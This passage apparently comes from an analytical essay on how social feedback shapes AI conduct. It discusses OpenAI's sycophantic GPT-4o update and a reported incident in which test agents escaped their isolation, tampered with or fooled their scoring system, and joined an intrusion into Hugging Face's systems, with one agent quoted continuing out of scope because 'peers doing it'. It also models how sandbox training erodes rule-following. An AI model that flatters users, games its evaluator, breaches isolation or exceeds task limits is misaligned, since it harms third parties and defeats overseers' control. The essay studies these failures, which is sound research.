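If harmful content rose only in the last version, El and Zou's explanation would be right, and Hendrycks's claim that competition can favour harmful systems would have direct support. If it rose just as much when the audience rated messages separately, a company without competitors would face the same problem. Real customers might also punish false claims once they received the product. El and Zou acknowledge that their simulated customers could not do this.

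OpenAI's published account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o describes the effect of training a deployed model on user approval. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI released it.

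Social feedback helped train the model, through users' ratings, and helped determine whether OpenAI released it, through their preferences in the trial. Complaints then led OpenAI to remove it. The account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the problem, because OpenAI had made several changes at once and believed they might have caused it in combination. Measuring the ratings' effect would require repeating the training without them. The account also doesn't show that users had begun to reward more flattery because they were getting more of it.

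### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in a test of their cybersecurity skills. Each had its own task and a computing environment that was supposed to be separate from the others. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data.

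OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR each published an account. According to Brennan and colleagues' summary, METR's investigators found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that scored them rather than their assigned tasks. For 30% to 40% of the targets, the task could not be completed in the intended way. The investigators also found that some agents refused to take part or held back, and some helped others with no benefit to themselves.

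METR classified the event as a misalignment incident. It fits the sense of misalignment in which an AI departs from limits set beforehand, because some agents recognised that the intrusion was outside the scope of their task. Großmann quotes one agent that acknowledged this but decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it".

That remark suggests that the example of other agents influenced at least one agent. But the remark includes two reasons, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour. Models also exploit flawed tests when working alone. At least three explanations fit what happened.

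| Explanation | What truly isolated agents would do | What would happen if they received technical findings but no news of other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent would have tried it anyway | Attempt it about as often | Little change |
| Agents lacked the knowledge, and others supplied it | Rarely attempt it | Attempts rise sharply |
| Agents treated others' behaviour as permission | Rarely attempt it | Attempts stay rare |

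These explanations could all be partly true, and we can't tell from the incident how much each contributed because there was no matching group of isolated agents. The figure of 700 doesn't help much either, because the agents were reading one another's messages and so were not independent cases. A single persuasive message early on might have changed the total by hundreds.

For a proper comparison, researchers could give the same tasks to isolated agents in a secure simulation, then show some of them the technical findings, some reports that others had joined in, and some messages from agents that had refused. The refusals matter because social feedback could also have restrained the group. If seeing others refuse made an agent less likely to join, a few early refusals might have kept the number that joined far below 700.

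The agents were being tested, not trained, so they probably influenced one another through the messages in their contexts rather than through changes to their weights. Deleting the messages would then remove that influence. If OpenAI had used the scores to train later models, whatever behavior raised the scores could have persisted in those models.

### Learning conduct from people

Feedback from others could also make agents behave better. *Rethinking AI Alignment* argues that reinforcement learning goes wrong when developers compress human values into fixed scores and stop updating them. It argues that alignment needs continuing feedback, and proposes training agents in social settings where others criticise their mistakes, track their reputations and impose sanctions.

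Brennan and colleagues give a mathematical account of how good conduct might develop this way and how later training could undo it. Their agents again have to choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, an office assistant might have to choose whether to share a document with someone who isn't authorised to see it. People reward finishing the task in some situations and following the rule in others. In a third group of situations, they sometimes reward one and sometimes the other.

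A designer could give the agent fixed weights for the two aims. But if the task has any weight, a sufficiently valuable task will outweigh the rule, so an urgent enough request will get the assistant to share a document that nobody should see. Brennan and colleagues instead consider an agent that keeps a count for each situation. If it has met a situation $n$ times, and people rewarded the task in $k$ of them, it puts the task first with probability

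$$f = \frac{1+k}{2+n}$$

A new agent starts with $f$ at one half. If people reward the task in 80% of cases, $f$ approaches 80%, the same mixture that grew fastest in the example of shared risk. If they never reward it, $f$ approaches zero, and after 100 such experiences the agent breaks the rule about 1% of the time. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialisation. In a simulated environment with 144 situations, after about nine experiences of each, socialisation came closer to what people rewarded than the best fixed weights did.

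Suppose a developer then trains this agent in a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. After $s$ rounds in the sandbox, the chance that it breaks the rule is

$$f = \frac{1+s}{102+s}$$

This reaches one half after 100 rounds, which equals the number of experiences the agent has with people. But the first violation will probably come much sooner. The chance of a violation in round $s$ is roughly $s/100$, so the chance of getting through $s$ rounds without one is roughly $e^{-s^2/200}$. That chance falls below one half after 12 rounds.

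| Experiences with people | How the agent remembers | Rounds until it breaks the rule half the time | Rounds until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Counts everything equally | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | Counts everything equally | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | Counts everything equally | 1,000 | 37 |
| 10 | Favours recent experience | 5 | 3 |
| Unlimited | Favours recent experience | 7 | 5 |

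A hundred times as much experience delays the full reversal a hundredfold, but delays the first violation only about ninefold. Running many copies makes the first violation happen sooner. If 100 copies start with 1,000 experiences, at least one will probably commit a violation within four rounds.

The last two rows describe an agent that moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards whatever the latest round rewarded, so its good conduct lasts only while people keep rewarding it. Even if unlimited experience with people had taught it to follow the rule perfectly, its chance of following the rule would fall to $0.9^7$, or 48%, after seven rounds in the sandbox.

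A long memory can also preserve bad conduct. After spending its first 100 rounds in the sandbox, an agent breaks the rule 99% of the time, and it then needs about 100 experiences with people to bring that rate back to 50%. An agent that favours recent experience recovers much faster and also adapts better when people change their minds about what is acceptable.

Brennan and colleagues tested these predictions on small neural networks in the same simulated environment. Some networks learned to predict which action people would reward, then moved to the sandbox after about 139 experiences of each situation. Those that kept training on their whole history broke strict rules about 12% of the time after 21 sandbox rounds per situation, close to the 13% for the counting agent. Those that trained only on the newest result broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four rounds.

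The results reversed when the sandbox came first. Networks that kept their whole history still broke strict rules about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds with people, while networks without that history broke them less than 10% of the time within about 30 rounds in total across all the situations. What the networks were trained to do also mattered. Those trained to repeat their own rewarded actions moved towards always choosing whichever action people rewarded more often, instead of learning the mixture that people rewarded.

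If a rule has no exceptions, a designer could make the forbidden action unavailable so that later training could not bring it back. But if the designer is wrong and people reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, a group that never takes it will last 20 encounters on average, assuming only copies that take the rewarded action survive. Real agents could often avoid this choice by asking for guidance, but the model does not include that option.

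Brennan and colleagues have proposed a similar experiment on a language model that would vary the model's depth of experience, the kind of training and the amount of history retained. It could show whether the pattern holds outside small networks. The experiment would need human feedback that rewards good conduct, because the same process would teach an agent to flatter people who reward flattery.

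The model also leaves out half of the social feedback loop, because people's rewards shape the agents but the agents never change what people reward. Großmann warns that AI systems may change the values by which people judge them. An agent that learned faithfully from people would then learn the changed values, even without a sandbox to corrupt it.
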